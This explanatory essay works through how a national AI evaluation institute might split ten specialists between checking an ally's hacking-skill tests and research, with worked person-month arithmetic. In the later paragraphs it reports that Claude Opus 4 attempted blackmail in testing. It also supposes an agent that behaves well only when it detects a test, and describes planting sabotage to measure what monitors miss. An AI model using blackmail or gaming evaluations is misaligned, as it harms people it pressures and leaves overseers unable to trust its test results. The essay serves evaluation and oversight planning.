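An institute that does both kinds of work still has to decide how to divide its staff between them. France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, has written advice for evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise. According to the AI Security Institute, INESIA recommends that they first establish what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. It also advises them to start with light testing, go deeper only if that turns something up, and state the limits of their findings.

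A hypothetical institute has ten evaluation specialists. An ally has offered to share its tests of new models' hacking skill, and a minister must decide whether to rely on them or keep testing every model at home. A large difference between the two institutes' scores for the same model is the result most likely to change the minister's mind. To check for this, two specialists could spend a month repeating a sample of the ally's tests on models already public, while the other eight continue their research.

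If the scores match, the institute could end up with more time for research. Suppose that it tests eight models a year and spends six person-months on each, which uses 48 of its 120 person-months. It now accepts the ally's results for four of them and spends half a person-month checking each one. This saves:

4 × (6 − 0.5) = 22 person-months a year

Keeping the two institutes' methods in line might take one specialist a full year, or 12 person-months, which would leave 10 extra person-months for research. The institute would still gain time with three accepted tests a year, but it would lose time with two.

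If the scores differ, a few more specialists could spend another month comparing logs. They might find a software fault, which is easy to fix, or they might find that the ally gives models less time or fewer tools. In the second case, the minister would have to decide whether the ally's test is strict enough. If both institutes' tests are so easy that every new model passes them, matching scores are no reason to rely on either test, and the two specialists should go back to research and write harder tasks.

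A different decision could call for a very different split of specialists. Suppose the minister wants to know whether an AI agent can run part of the tax system without human approval, and the worry is that it behaves well only when it detects a test. Repeating an existing alignment test with an ally would not help, because the agent might recognise it in both countries. The institute should assign nearly all its specialists to research, such as planting examples of sabotage and counting how many the monitors miss. Until they have an answer, they should tell the minister that no test yet justifies removing human approval.

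The French advice works best for decisions people already know they have to make. When Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Opus 4 would attempt blackmail, nobody had a pending decision about it. An institute that assigned all ten specialists to ministers' questions would probably miss such discoveries, so it should leave one or two of them free to look for problems nobody has asked about.
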